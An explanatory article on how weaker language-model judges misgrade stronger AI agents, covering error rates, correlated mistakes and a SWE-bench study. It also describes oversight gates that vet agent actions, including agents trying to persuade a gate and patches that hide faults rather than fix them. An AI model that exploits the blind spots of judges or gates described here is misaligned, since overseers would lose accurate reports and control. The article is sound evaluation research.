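# Systematic errors when weaker language models judge stronger AI agents

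## How language models grade other models' work

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates another model's work. Its verdict may be a score, a preference for one of two attempts, or a decision to allow or block an action. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the practice arose because human raters were slow and expensive, and automatic metrics, which compare an answer with a stored reference, worked poorly for open-ended writing. A language model could follow written grading instructions quickly.

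Judges first graded chatbot answers. They now also grade AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as running commands, editing files and searching the web. An agent's trajectory is the record of those steps (its messages, its tool calls and their results).

The judge is often a smaller, cheaper model than the agent it grades. Many of its mistakes are systematic, meaning they recur for the same kinds of work or the same agents instead of cancelling out over many verdicts. Companies use these verdicts to decide which agent to release and what an agent may do on a customer's computer, so the direction of the mistakes matters as well as their number.

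### One task, from request to verdict

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a made-up task in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a web application that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The agent reads the authentication files, finds the code that compares passwords, changes it and runs some tests. It then writes a closing message saying that it has fixed the fault, and hands over a patch, the list of lines it added and removed.

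The most direct way to find out whether the agent succeeded is to run tests that it did not write. One test tries to log in with an empty password, another with no password value, and the application must refuse both. The result is the reference outcome, which researchers later compare with the judge's verdict. This outcome can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

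Tests only cover what somebody thought to test. The patch could pass both and still be badly written, so the example also has a language model grade the code against a written rubric. For much of the work that people give to agents, nobody has written tests, and a judge has to decide from the request and some part of the record. In the experiments on coding agents in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), the judge received the name of the software project, the description of the fault and the patch, but could not run anything. It answered RESOLVED or NOT_RESOLVED and gave a probability. Given the password patch, such a judge would have to work out from the changed lines alone whether an empty string still gets through somewhere.

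Reference outcomes can be wrong too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop software, all of which the benchmarks' own checking scripts had marked as failures. It found 23 of these verdicts wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the script rejected it, and in 7 the task itself was broken. One battery-percentage task was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery information to read. So when a judge and a reference outcome disagree, the judge is more likely to be wrong in most settings, but the error may be in the reference outcome.

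### Four places for a judge

The simplest use is scoring a finished run, as in the password example. A model can also grade an agent's work while the agent is still running. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that lets the user set a condition, such as all the authentication tests passing and the code-style check being clean. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn a small, fast model reads the conversation and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn, using the reason as guidance. The work therefore ends too early if the model wrongly returns "met", and a wrong "not yet met" sends the agent back to change something that was fine.

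Teams also use judges to compare versions of an agent. They run the old and new versions on the same tasks, have a judge score both, and release the new one if it scores higher. Some teams show the judge two attempts side by side and ask which is better. The practice assumes that when the same judge scores both versions, a difference in judged success reflects a difference in actual success, an assumption that Li says "is rarely stated". This holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both versions. If the rate depends on which agent produced the work, the error is differential, and it can make the worse version look better.

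A judge can also act as a pre-execution gate, which allows or blocks an action before it runs. Suppose the password task requires a command that reaches outside the project's folder. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it may act freely, and must request approval to do anything beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a separate reviewer agent decides on the request instead of the user and returns its reasons. After a denial, the main agent is instructed to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of agent actions inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies 7. The agent finds a safer route after 4 of those denials and stops to ask the user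 after the other 3.

Gates exist because people are poor at reviewing permission requests when they have to do it all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see, many presumably by reflex. Unlike a grade, a gate's verdict depends on what the user authorised and what the action could damage, and a competent command can fail on either count.

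The remaining role is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Tests can supply the reward where they exist, and a judge can supply it elsewhere, which You and colleagues list among the main uses of judges today. The judge's mistakes can then affect the model's behaviour as well as its reported scores. If the judge accepts password patches that merely hide the fault, training will make such patches more common.

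### Why the judge is often the weaker model

One reason is cost, because every verdict requires a paid model call and an evaluation can need thousands of them. Li requested 8,750 verdicts from each judge to grade 35 coding agents on 250 tasks. Claude Code's goal-checking model is by default Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's model families, and Anthropic describes its cost as "typically negligible" compared with what the agent spends. The cost would not be negligible if the judge were as large as the agent and reread the whole conversation after every turn. Small models are also getting cheaper. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July 2026, according to *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes.

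Delay matters most for gates, because the agent must wait for the verdict. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, wanted a small model for its gate so that it "stayed fast and inexpensive to run". But models set to reason less were not always faster, since a model that had difficulty interpreting the policy or the command could take more time and produce more text, only to reach a worse answer. Cursor settled on a small model with enough reasoning to reach a clear decision.

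Teams also tend to keep the same judge, sometimes deliberately. If they changed the judge and the agent at the same time, they could not tell which one moved the score. They would also have to check a new judge against human verdicts before trusting its scores. But they upgrade the agent every few months, so a judge that matched its agent at first can end up much weaker than the agent without anyone having chosen a weaker judge. The usual check for judge drift, which re-scores a frozen set of labelled examples, will not reveal this. Li notes that such a check cannot detect errors that arise from the new agent's outputs, because the set does not include them.

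Several current products work this way. Besides the goal checker on Haiku, Claude Code has a gate called auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation for the permission modes, the gate runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, regardless of which model the user picked for the work, with exceptions such as when an organisation has excluded Sonnet 5. At launch, the gate ran on Sonnet 4.6, also regardless of the session's model, according to the documentation Willison quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. So Anthropic does upgrade the gate's model, but on a separate schedule from the models that do the work. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. Cursor's gate is also the default for its new users.

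Codex is a less clear case. In April 2026 its reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a capable model, running on a low reasoning setting. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-5.4 from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT, so the reviewer may now be a different model.

None of these companies claims that a small judge is as good as a large one. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better in their tests at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended. The judge is also not always weaker than the agent. Li's judges included Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than the Claude models behind several of the agents it graded.

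### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of error. It makes a false acceptance when it passes work that failed or allows an action it should have blocked, and a false rejection when it fails sound work or blocks a harmless action.

Research papers mostly use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but the terms swap meanings between fields. In papers on grading, a positive is a verdict of success, so Li's false positive rate is the share of failed patches that the judge accepts. In security, a positive is an alarm, so the false positive rate in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks. The dangerous actions it lets through are false negatives. A reader who applies the security definition to Li's rate will mistake a judge that is too lenient for one that is too strict.

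In an invented example of how the two errors combine, an agent makes 100 runs, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail according to the reference outcome. The judge accepts 54 of the successes and 24 of the failures.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Run failed | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The false rejection rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The judge accepts 78 of the 100 runs, so it reports a success rate of 78% for an agent whose true rate is 60%.

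The Youden index, written J, puts both errors into one number. It is the acceptance rate on good work minus the acceptance rate on bad work:

J = 54/60 − 24/40 = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the quality of the work has J = 0, because it accepts good and bad work equally often.

J is more informative than the judged success rate, which can be correct even when the judge can't distinguish successes from failures. On average, a judge that accepts 60% of runs at random will pass 36 of the 60 successes and 24 of the 40 failures, giving the correct success rate of 60% but a J of 0. Agreement with the reference outcome has a similar weakness. The judge in the table agrees with it on 70 of the 100 runs, but if 95 of the runs had been successes, a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 95. *Google warns LLM judges are biased &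 unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the same warning from Google, that a lenient judge looks accurate while missing the errors when most items in a test set are valid.

J also determines how much of a real improvement appears in the judged success rate. The judged rate equals the false acceptance rate plus J times the true success rate, which for the table gives 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.78. If a new version of the agent succeeds on 70 runs instead of 60 and the judge's two error rates stay the same, the judged rate becomes 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.81. The true rate has risen by ten points but the judged rate by only three, a difference that sampling noise can easily hide with 100 runs.

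Published percentages do not always have the same denominator. In the table, the judge wrongly rejects 6 of the 60 successful runs (10%), but those 6 make up 27% of its 22 rejections. Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that had already received a fail, so their figure of 15.3%, like the 27%, is the share of fails that were undeserved rather than the share of successful runs that were failed.

### The capability gap and two other handicaps

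The capability gap is the difference between how well the agent and the judge would do the task. Researchers can measure it by giving the judge's model the same tasks and tools as the agent and comparing their success rates. If the agent repairs 80 out of 100 faults and the judge's model repairs 50, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap between the same two models can vary by task. They might perform equally well on simple refunds but very differently on password code.

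A small judge usually has two disadvantages besides this capability gap, and either can cause errors even if the judge and the agent are the same model.

A judge often has less information than the agent had. The agent that fixed the password fault could open every file in the project and watch the tests run, while Li's judges were given only a patch. You et al. observe that the record may lack the deciding evidence, such as the state of a database or the result of executing the code. A judge cannot recover that evidence by reading the record more skillfully. Gomes and McPeak give the example of the command `python script.py`, whose safety depends on what is in the file, and they let their gate open the file.

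Designers sometimes withhold information from the judging model on purpose. The gate in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or most tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the gate to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they can contain hidden hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, restoring both made the gate worse at catching agents that overstep their instructions. Without them, however, the gate cannot always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the gate cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning.

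The other handicap is having less time to reason. An agent may work on a patch for an hour, while the judge may have to answer at once. In Anthropic's published design for auto mode, the judge first gives a one-word verdict on whether to block an action. If the verdict is to block, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second review clears most of the harmless actions flagged by the first. Part of that difference comes from the instructions, because the model is told to err on the side of blocking in the first review, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time.

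When Claude Code runs on one of Anthropic's largest models, the default gate has all of these handicaps at once. A wrong verdict from that gate is weak evidence about the capability gap, because the same small model might have decided correctly with one more file to read or a few more seconds. To isolate the gap, an experiment has to change the judge's model while keeping its input and reasoning allowance the same.

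## Whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one

The usual argument for using a weak judge is that checking work is easier than doing it. Factoring is the standard example. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. If agents' work were like this, a small model could grade an agent on tasks the small model could never do itself.

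Some of that work is like this, but the argument depends on several premises, each of which holds for only some tasks.

### When checking is easier than doing

A weaker judge needs an easy way to check the stronger model's work. It can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, and a program by running tests that somebody has already written. If an agent's password patch still lets in a user with an empty password, even a very weak model can see that from the failed test. Without tests, or the means to run them, the judge has to work out from the code what the program would do, which takes much of the skill needed to write it.

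*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on both solving problems and judging answers to them. When judging, a model read one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. All four models did better as judges than as solvers in maths, but worse in coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but picked the correct program in only 64% of the pairs, where it had to read the programs without running them. There were only 42 coding pairs, and the models are old by now.

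For a weaker judge to catch an error, the error also has to be in one place. Anyone who checks line 7 of a calculation can see a slip there. If the agent never considered a case, no single line is wrong, so the judge can only notice the omission by knowing which cases the problem has, and that is often the difficult part.

The best evidence for this premise comes from maths. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had three models write solutions to very hard problems and then check their own steps, with human annotators deciding which steps were right. The models checked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the paper suggests that judges may therefore not need to be as powerful as the models they check. This comparison sets a low standard, though, because a judge that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the correct steps,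 so its checking score would equal the writing score. Each model also checked only its own work, so the experiment did not include a weaker judge.

Another premise is that the judge checks the work instead of solving the problem again and comparing answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined judges' written reasoning in *Variation in Verification* and found that the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the other model's solution with their own. For a judge that works this way, checking can't be easier than solving, because the judge has to solve the problem as part of checking.

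Finally, the argument assumes that a strong agent's mistakes are as easy to spot as a weak agent's. There is reason to doubt this even without data, because a capable agent catches many of its obvious mistakes while it works, so a larger share of those that remain are hard to spot.

### A judge that marks against its own answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how models' scores change when another model's answers serve as the answer key. They used existing multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM and 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face. The most accurate model from each company or model family acted as a judge, and another model's answer counted as correct if it matched the judge's. The researchers then compared these scores with the true ones.

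Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. A judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as wrong, which explains the understatement. The overstatement arises because models tend to make the same mistakes, and the judge marks every mistake it shares as correct. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options.

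An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Out of 100 questions, a weaker agent gets 50 right, the judge gets 70 right, and a stronger agent gets 90 right. The judge gets every question right that the weaker agent does, and the stronger agent gets every question right that the judge does. When the judge and an agent are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Agent right on 50 | Agent right on 90 |
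|---|---|---|
| Both right (judge accepts) | 50 | 70 |
| Only the judge right (judge rejects) | 20 | 0 |
| Only the agent right (judge rejects) | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer (judge accepts) | 18 | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers (judge rejects) | 12 | 4 |
| Judged score | 68 | 76 |

The agents' true scores differ by 40 points, but the judge's scores for them differ by only 8. The judge and the questions are the same for both agents, yet the judge's J is 0.64 for the weaker agent (50/50 − 18/50) and 0.18 for the stronger one (70/90 − 6/10). This is differential error, and it comes entirely from how strong each agent is relative to the judge.

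Once an agent is more accurate than the judge, further improvement lowers its score. An agent that is right on 80 questions would score 82, because the judge accepts 70 right answers and 12 shared mistakes. If the agent improved to 90, its score would fall by 6 points. A perfect agent would score 70, the same as the judge's own accuracy.

Nesting is only an approximation, because a stronger model usually misses some questions that a weaker one gets right. Models can also easily share a mistake on multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong options, whereas a faulty patch can be wrong in many more ways. Having more options lowered the agreement, but not to the level of chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models,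 so 60% may be too low for a strong judge and a strong agent.

Kim and colleagues' judges never saw the other models' reasoning, which is a bigger difference from ordinary practice. Most judges do see that reasoning, and it can change their minds, sometimes wrongly.

### Hard problems and strong agents cause different errors

Zhou and colleagues tested judges that read the whole solution. They had 15 models, ranging from the small Gemma2-2B to GPT-4o, attempt 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, 64 times each. Each model then judged a sample of all the models' solutions without an answer key, writing out its reasoning before declaring a solution correct or incorrect. A problem counted as hard if few attempts at it succeeded. This design let the researchers examine separately the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that wrote the solution and the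 strength of the judge.

The writer's strength mainly affected false acceptance. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, which is better at hard maths problems than the judge is. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference can't be explained by strong models failing on harder problems, where mistakes are harder to find. Nearly all the judges showed a similar increase in all three subjects.

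The researchers suggest that weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. A weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself, contains an arithmetic error or stops before the final answer. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there, which produces a coherent argument for a wrong answer. To test this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors, and it found fewer in the stronger models' work. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because GPT-4.1-mini is itself a small judge and may have missed strong models' errors for the same reason the other judges did.

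Problem difficulty mainly affected false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the errors that automatic graders make, reports that the judge in this study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Its rejection of wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty. The judge's habit of re-solving the problem accounts for much of the false rejection on hard problems. Its own answer to these is often wrong, and it then rejects a correct solution that disagrees. In the hard set, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake, which leaves more than half of them unexplained.

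A judge that re-solves a hard question with few options can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose there are three options, the judge's own answer is wrong, and it accepts only answers that match its own. It then rejects every correct answer. If the agent's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the judge accepts half of them, so its J is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found worse-than-chance judging on the hardest verbal reasoning questions, many of which have three or four options.

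When a team upgrades its agent but keeps the same judge, the judge probably makes both kinds of error more often. It accepts a larger share of the new agent's failures because they are harder to spot. It also rejects a larger share of the successes, because the additional ones come on harder problems, where the judge is most likely to reject correct work. Both errors lower J, but accepting failures raises the judged score and rejecting successes lowers it.

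This is also why weak judges do not always understate strong agents the way the judge in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. The earlier example had agents that are right on 50 and 90 of 100 questions. If the questions are easy enough that the judge accepts every right answer, false acceptance rates of 32% and 83% would give these agents scores of 66 and about 98. They scored 68 and 76 when the judge marked against its own answers. A judge tends to overrate a strong agent when it follows the agent's argument and to underrate it when it compares the agent's answers with its own. Most judges probably use both methods to some extent.

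Part of the difficulty seems to come from the agent's strength alone, not from the capability gap between agent and judge. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B by discarding the solutions each judge rejected and measuring how much the success rate improved among the rest. When the strongest models wrote the solutions, the two judges performed similarly, and neither raised the success rate by more than about 10 percentage points. The better judge was most useful with weaker writers and problems of medium difficulty. However, the same 15 models served as both writers and judges, so no judge in the main experiment was stronger than the strongest writer. A follow-up with the far larger Qwen3-235B showed the same trends, but the study doesn't establish how a judge well above the agent's level would perform.

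Extra reasoning helped somewhat. Unlike the ordinary judges, two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were better at catching mistakes on easier problems. But they also caught fewer mistakes when the writer was stronger, as the ordinary judges did.

These results are for single answers to questions with a known solution. An agent's trajectory gives a judge more to read and more places to look for a mistake, so the percentages may not hold for agents.

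### Whether good solvers make good judges

If judges fail because they can't solve the problem, a model's score as a solver should predict its score as a judge. Studies differ on how well it predicts this.

Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy as a solver. Over all 350 pairs in JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. These are weak results for the judges, because a guess is more likely to be right when choosing between two answers than when coming up with one.

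Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and also found that better solvers were generally better judges at the level of whole datasets. Each judge did better on questions it had answered correctly itself. But the researchers noticed that the questions a judge can answer are mostly easy, so the agent's answer is usually right too. Most of the judges were strongly inclined to say "correct", and on average they accepted 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than were right. A judge with this inclination looks good on easy questions whether or not it has used its knowledge.

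The researchers therefore measured, question by question, how closely solving a question correlated with judging it correctly, after controlling for whether the agent was right. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3, and none was above 0.5. Easy questions can lower the correlation, because a judge that solves nearly all of them leaves little variation to measure. But on the college-level questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where there was plenty of variation, all 11 correlations were below 0.3. Even strong judges often accepted a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly on their own. Lin and colleagues' judges were mostly stronger than the agents, so their result shows that being able to solve a problem is not enough to judge it reliably, but it is weaker evidence about judges that can't solve the problem.

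The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a model can be better than another at both solving and judging on average without succeeding at both on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues also found that the relationship between solving and judging accuracy depends on difficulty. For medium problems it was nearly linear, with correlations above 0.9. For hard maths problems it flattened out. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of them and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they judged almost equally well. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points.

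Solving scores therefore work reasonably well for choosing between models of very different ability, but poorly when the models are similar. For example, in *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), Qwen 2.5 72B was the best solver, but the smaller Qwen 2.5 14B was the better judge on all three maths datasets.

The most capable judges are also less easily swayed by presentation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdict when the order of two answers was swapped. The small Qwen3-1.7B did so 32% of the time, and models from the Chinese company MiniMax 12–15%. Padding an answer with empty text swayed the small model in 55% of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13%. Even the best judges were still swayed, and the sample was eight judges on one dataset, so other differences between the models may explain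 the gap.

JudgeBench is now mainly of historical interest. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 51% on it, which Tan and colleagues considered about as good as guessing. The version they published in 2025 already included a score of 81% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o had written all the answers, so o3-mini was judging a larger model's work, and it did so rather well. But o3-mini was better than GPT-4o at this kind of reasoning, so this was not a case of a weaker model judging a stronger one.

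### Judges trained on older models' answers

Training can make a small model a better judge than its general ability would suggest. In JudgeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the company Skywork had trained to score answers gave the correct answer the higher score in 62% of pairs. The same Llama model without this training was right on 41%, and GPT-4o, judging its own answers, was right on 57%. Part of the lead comes from the scoring rules, because Tan and colleagues showed the ordinary judges each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, while a model that scores each answer separately can't contradict itself. On the coding pairs, the trained model got half right, which is no better than guessing.

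A finetuned judge learns from the mistakes of particular models, which newer models then replace. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained nine judges (three base models, three training methods) to pick the correct solution to olympiad-style maths problems. The training answers came from older models that solved about 25% of the problems, and the test answers came from newer models that solved about 45%.

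All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of the drop came from the newer models' mistakes being harder to find, rather than from out-of-date training, because the same base models without any training as judges also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. A cleaner measure of the effect of out-of-date training is how much better a judge does on the new answers when its training uses new answers too. That gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, and the largest was for a judge built on Ministral-8B, one of the smaller models.

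The retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points on the older models' answers, and some improved. Some judges had more trouble with new questions than with new models. The largest, built on Mistral-24B, did up to 10 points worse on questions outside its training set than on new answers to questions in it, even when the same models had written the answers. So a team may need to retrain its judge as urgently when it changes the agent's tasks as when it changes the agent.

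### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may also favour agents from its own model family, which is easy to confuse with the effect of the capability gap. In Kim and colleagues' data, some judges inflated the scores of models from their own company much more than those of other models. Shared mistakes can produce this inflation without any favouritism. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company were 6.6 percentage points more likely to agree when both were wrong, and two models with the same underlying architecture were 7.6 points more likely to. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points.

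Judges can also favour stronger models even when they are wrong. Stephan and colleagues had judges compare two solutions to a maths problem. When exactly one was right, judges usually picked it if it came from the stronger model, but their accuracy was often below 20% if it came from the weaker one. The researchers could predict 70–75% of verdicts from simple features of the wording, which suggests that judges respond partly to the way a competent model writes. Because judges tend to be fairly strong models, a preference for competent-sounding answers could be mistaken for a bias towards related models.

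Models can also have a separate difficulty judging their own work. When Tan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's answers with pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. The other four judges lost between 1 and 7 points, so Claude's pairs were somewhat harder for every judge but much harder for Claude. Preference for its own writing can't explain this, because Claude had written both answers in every pair. More likely, the mistakes that lead a model to write a wrong argument also lead it to accept that argument as a judge.

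The effect of the writer's strength does not depend on the judge and writer being related. Zhou and colleagues' 17% rejection rate comes from one Qwen model judging another, so the relationship may have made it worse. But the decline appeared for nearly all 15 judges, which came from several companies. Singh and colleagues never trained a judge on its own base model's answers, and both answers in each pair came from the same model, yet newer models' answers were still harder to judge.

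Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more mistakes even after allowing for company and architecture, so choosing a judge from another company removes only part of the problem. They recommend measuring error rates separately for every combination of judge and judged model. A team could also estimate the effects of family and ability separately by giving the same answers to several judges. Comparing two judges with similar solving scores, one from the agent's family and one from outside it, estimates the family effect. Comparing a stronger and a weaker judge from the same outside family estimates the effect of the judge's ability.

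## When the judge accepts work that failed

The finding that judges accept more wrong answers from stronger models is based on single answers to questions with a known solution. Li looked for the same pattern in the work of coding agents, using 250 issues (written reports of faults in open-source software) from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Li collected the patches that 35 publicly released agents had already submitted for these issues. All 35 run on mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model issue commands, so they differ mainly in which model they use. The projects' own tests determine whether a patch counts as correct, and by that measure the weakest agent fixed 20.0% of the issues and the strongest 77.6%.

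Three judges read each issue and patch without running any code. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through, so Li left it out of the main results.

| Judge | False acceptance, median agent | False acceptance, lowest to highest agent | False rejection, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
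| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Gemini and GPT-5 mini passed about two-thirds of the failed patches from a typical agent. GPT-6 Sol passed fewer, partly because it is stricter overall and rejects more sound patches too. It still separates sound patches from failed ones better than the others. Combining the medians gives a J of about 0.38 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini.

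### Comparing agents on the same issue

The wide ranges in the table could arise even if judges treat all agents alike, because agents fail on different issues. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of failed patches on hard issues and 40% on easy ones, whichever agent wrote them. A strong agent that fails only on ten hard issues has a false acceptance rate of 80%. A weak agent that fails on ten hard and ten easy issues has a rate of 60%, since the judge accepts 12 of its 20 failures. The strong agent's failures look more convincing only because they were all on hard issues.

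Li removed this effect by comparing agents within each issue. When an agent failed to fix an issue, Li compared the judge's verdict on its patch with the share of other agents' failed patches that the judge accepted on the same issue. Li then averaged the differences over issues. In the example, the judge has an 80% chance of accepting either agent's failed patch on a hard issue, so the difference is zero.

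In the real data, the judges still accepted failed patches more readily from agents with higher success rates, compared with other agents' failures on the same issues. Agents' rankings by success rate and by this within-issue measure of false acceptance had a correlation of 0.83 for Gemini, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, with a mean of 0.82. The measure was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' sound patches, but that increase was smaller, so J was lower for stronger agents.

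To check whether the method itself could produce such a correlation, Li shuffled the verdicts among agents that had the same outcome on the same issue. The average correlation fell to about zero, and none of 200 shuffles came near the observed value. The judges rejected all the failed patches that were empty, but excluding those patches lowered the mean correlation only to 0.78.

A follow-up used eight agents built on OpenHands, a different agent program, with models ranging from a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet to GPT-5. The mean correlation was 0.94, and only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight agents would give a result that extreme. Because the judges and the 250 issues were the same, the follow-up shows that the pattern isn't specific to mini-SWE-agent, but not that it holds for other issues.

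Evaluations of web agents, which operate websites through a browser, show a similar pattern. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared language model judges' verdicts on the trajectories of four such agents with experts' labels of success or failure. Li reanalysed 1,106 of these trajectories with 15 evaluators, one of them a set of fixed rules. Compared with other agents' failures on the same tasks, all 15 accepted failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often (by 5.0 points on average) and failures by the weakest, Llama 3.3, less often (by 6.7 points). Even the Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often than other agents', so a preference for the judge's own model family is an unlikely explanation. But the evaluators all judged the same four agents, and with so few agents the correlation between an agent's strength and how often its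 failures were accepted could be due to chance (p = 0.17). In customer-service conversations, three of Li's four judges also accepted more failures from the stronger of two agents.

The web judges were much less lenient overall. One GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. Lù and colleagues still concluded that none of their 12 judges was reliable, because at least 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. Both findings can be true because the web agents failed most of the time. If 26 of 100 runs succeed, and the judge accepts 22 of those and 10 of the 74 failures, it has accepted only 14% of the failures, but they make up 31% of the runs it accepted, and a team that trains an agent on the accepted runs would be training it on those failures too.

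### What this leaves open about the capability gap

Li varied how strong the agents were but never measured how many of the issues the judges could have fixed, so the study doesn't isolate the capability gap. The only hint of its size comes from GPT-5 mini, a judge that was also the model inside two of the agents. Those agents fixed 62.4% and 56.4% of the issues, 15 to 21 percentage points fewer than the best agent.

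GPT-6 Sol belongs to a later generation than the GPT-5 models among the agents and could probably have fixed more of the issues than most of them. If stronger agents' failures convinced only weaker judges, GPT-6 Sol should have shown a lower correlation than GPT-5 mini, but its correlation was the highest of the three judges. This suggests that the agent's strength matters in itself, as Zhou and colleagues also found for single answers. The evidence is inconclusive because there were only three judges and their ability wasn't measured. A stronger judge may make fewer false acceptances overall, as GPT-6 Sol did, and still be affected just as much by agent strength.

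The association isn't evidence of cause either. Stronger agents also tend to be newer, come from particular companies and write code in a different style, and any of these could make a failed patch look better. A cleaner test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how long they reason. Only one of the 20 pairs of successive versions that Li selected differs in that way alone, and the success rates of its two versions are less than a percentage point apart.

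Faulty tests could also produce the pattern if they wrongly failed more patches from strong agents than from weak ones. Li had another model re-check a sample of the labels. It disputed the labels on about a quarter of the accepted failures, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Li had also prepared a blind review by two human engineers, but neither had supplied any labels when the paper came out.

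### Near misses

When strong agents fail, their work may simply be closer to correct. A patch that handles nine cases out of ten looks much like one that handles all ten, and a judge that can't run the code may not notice the missing case.

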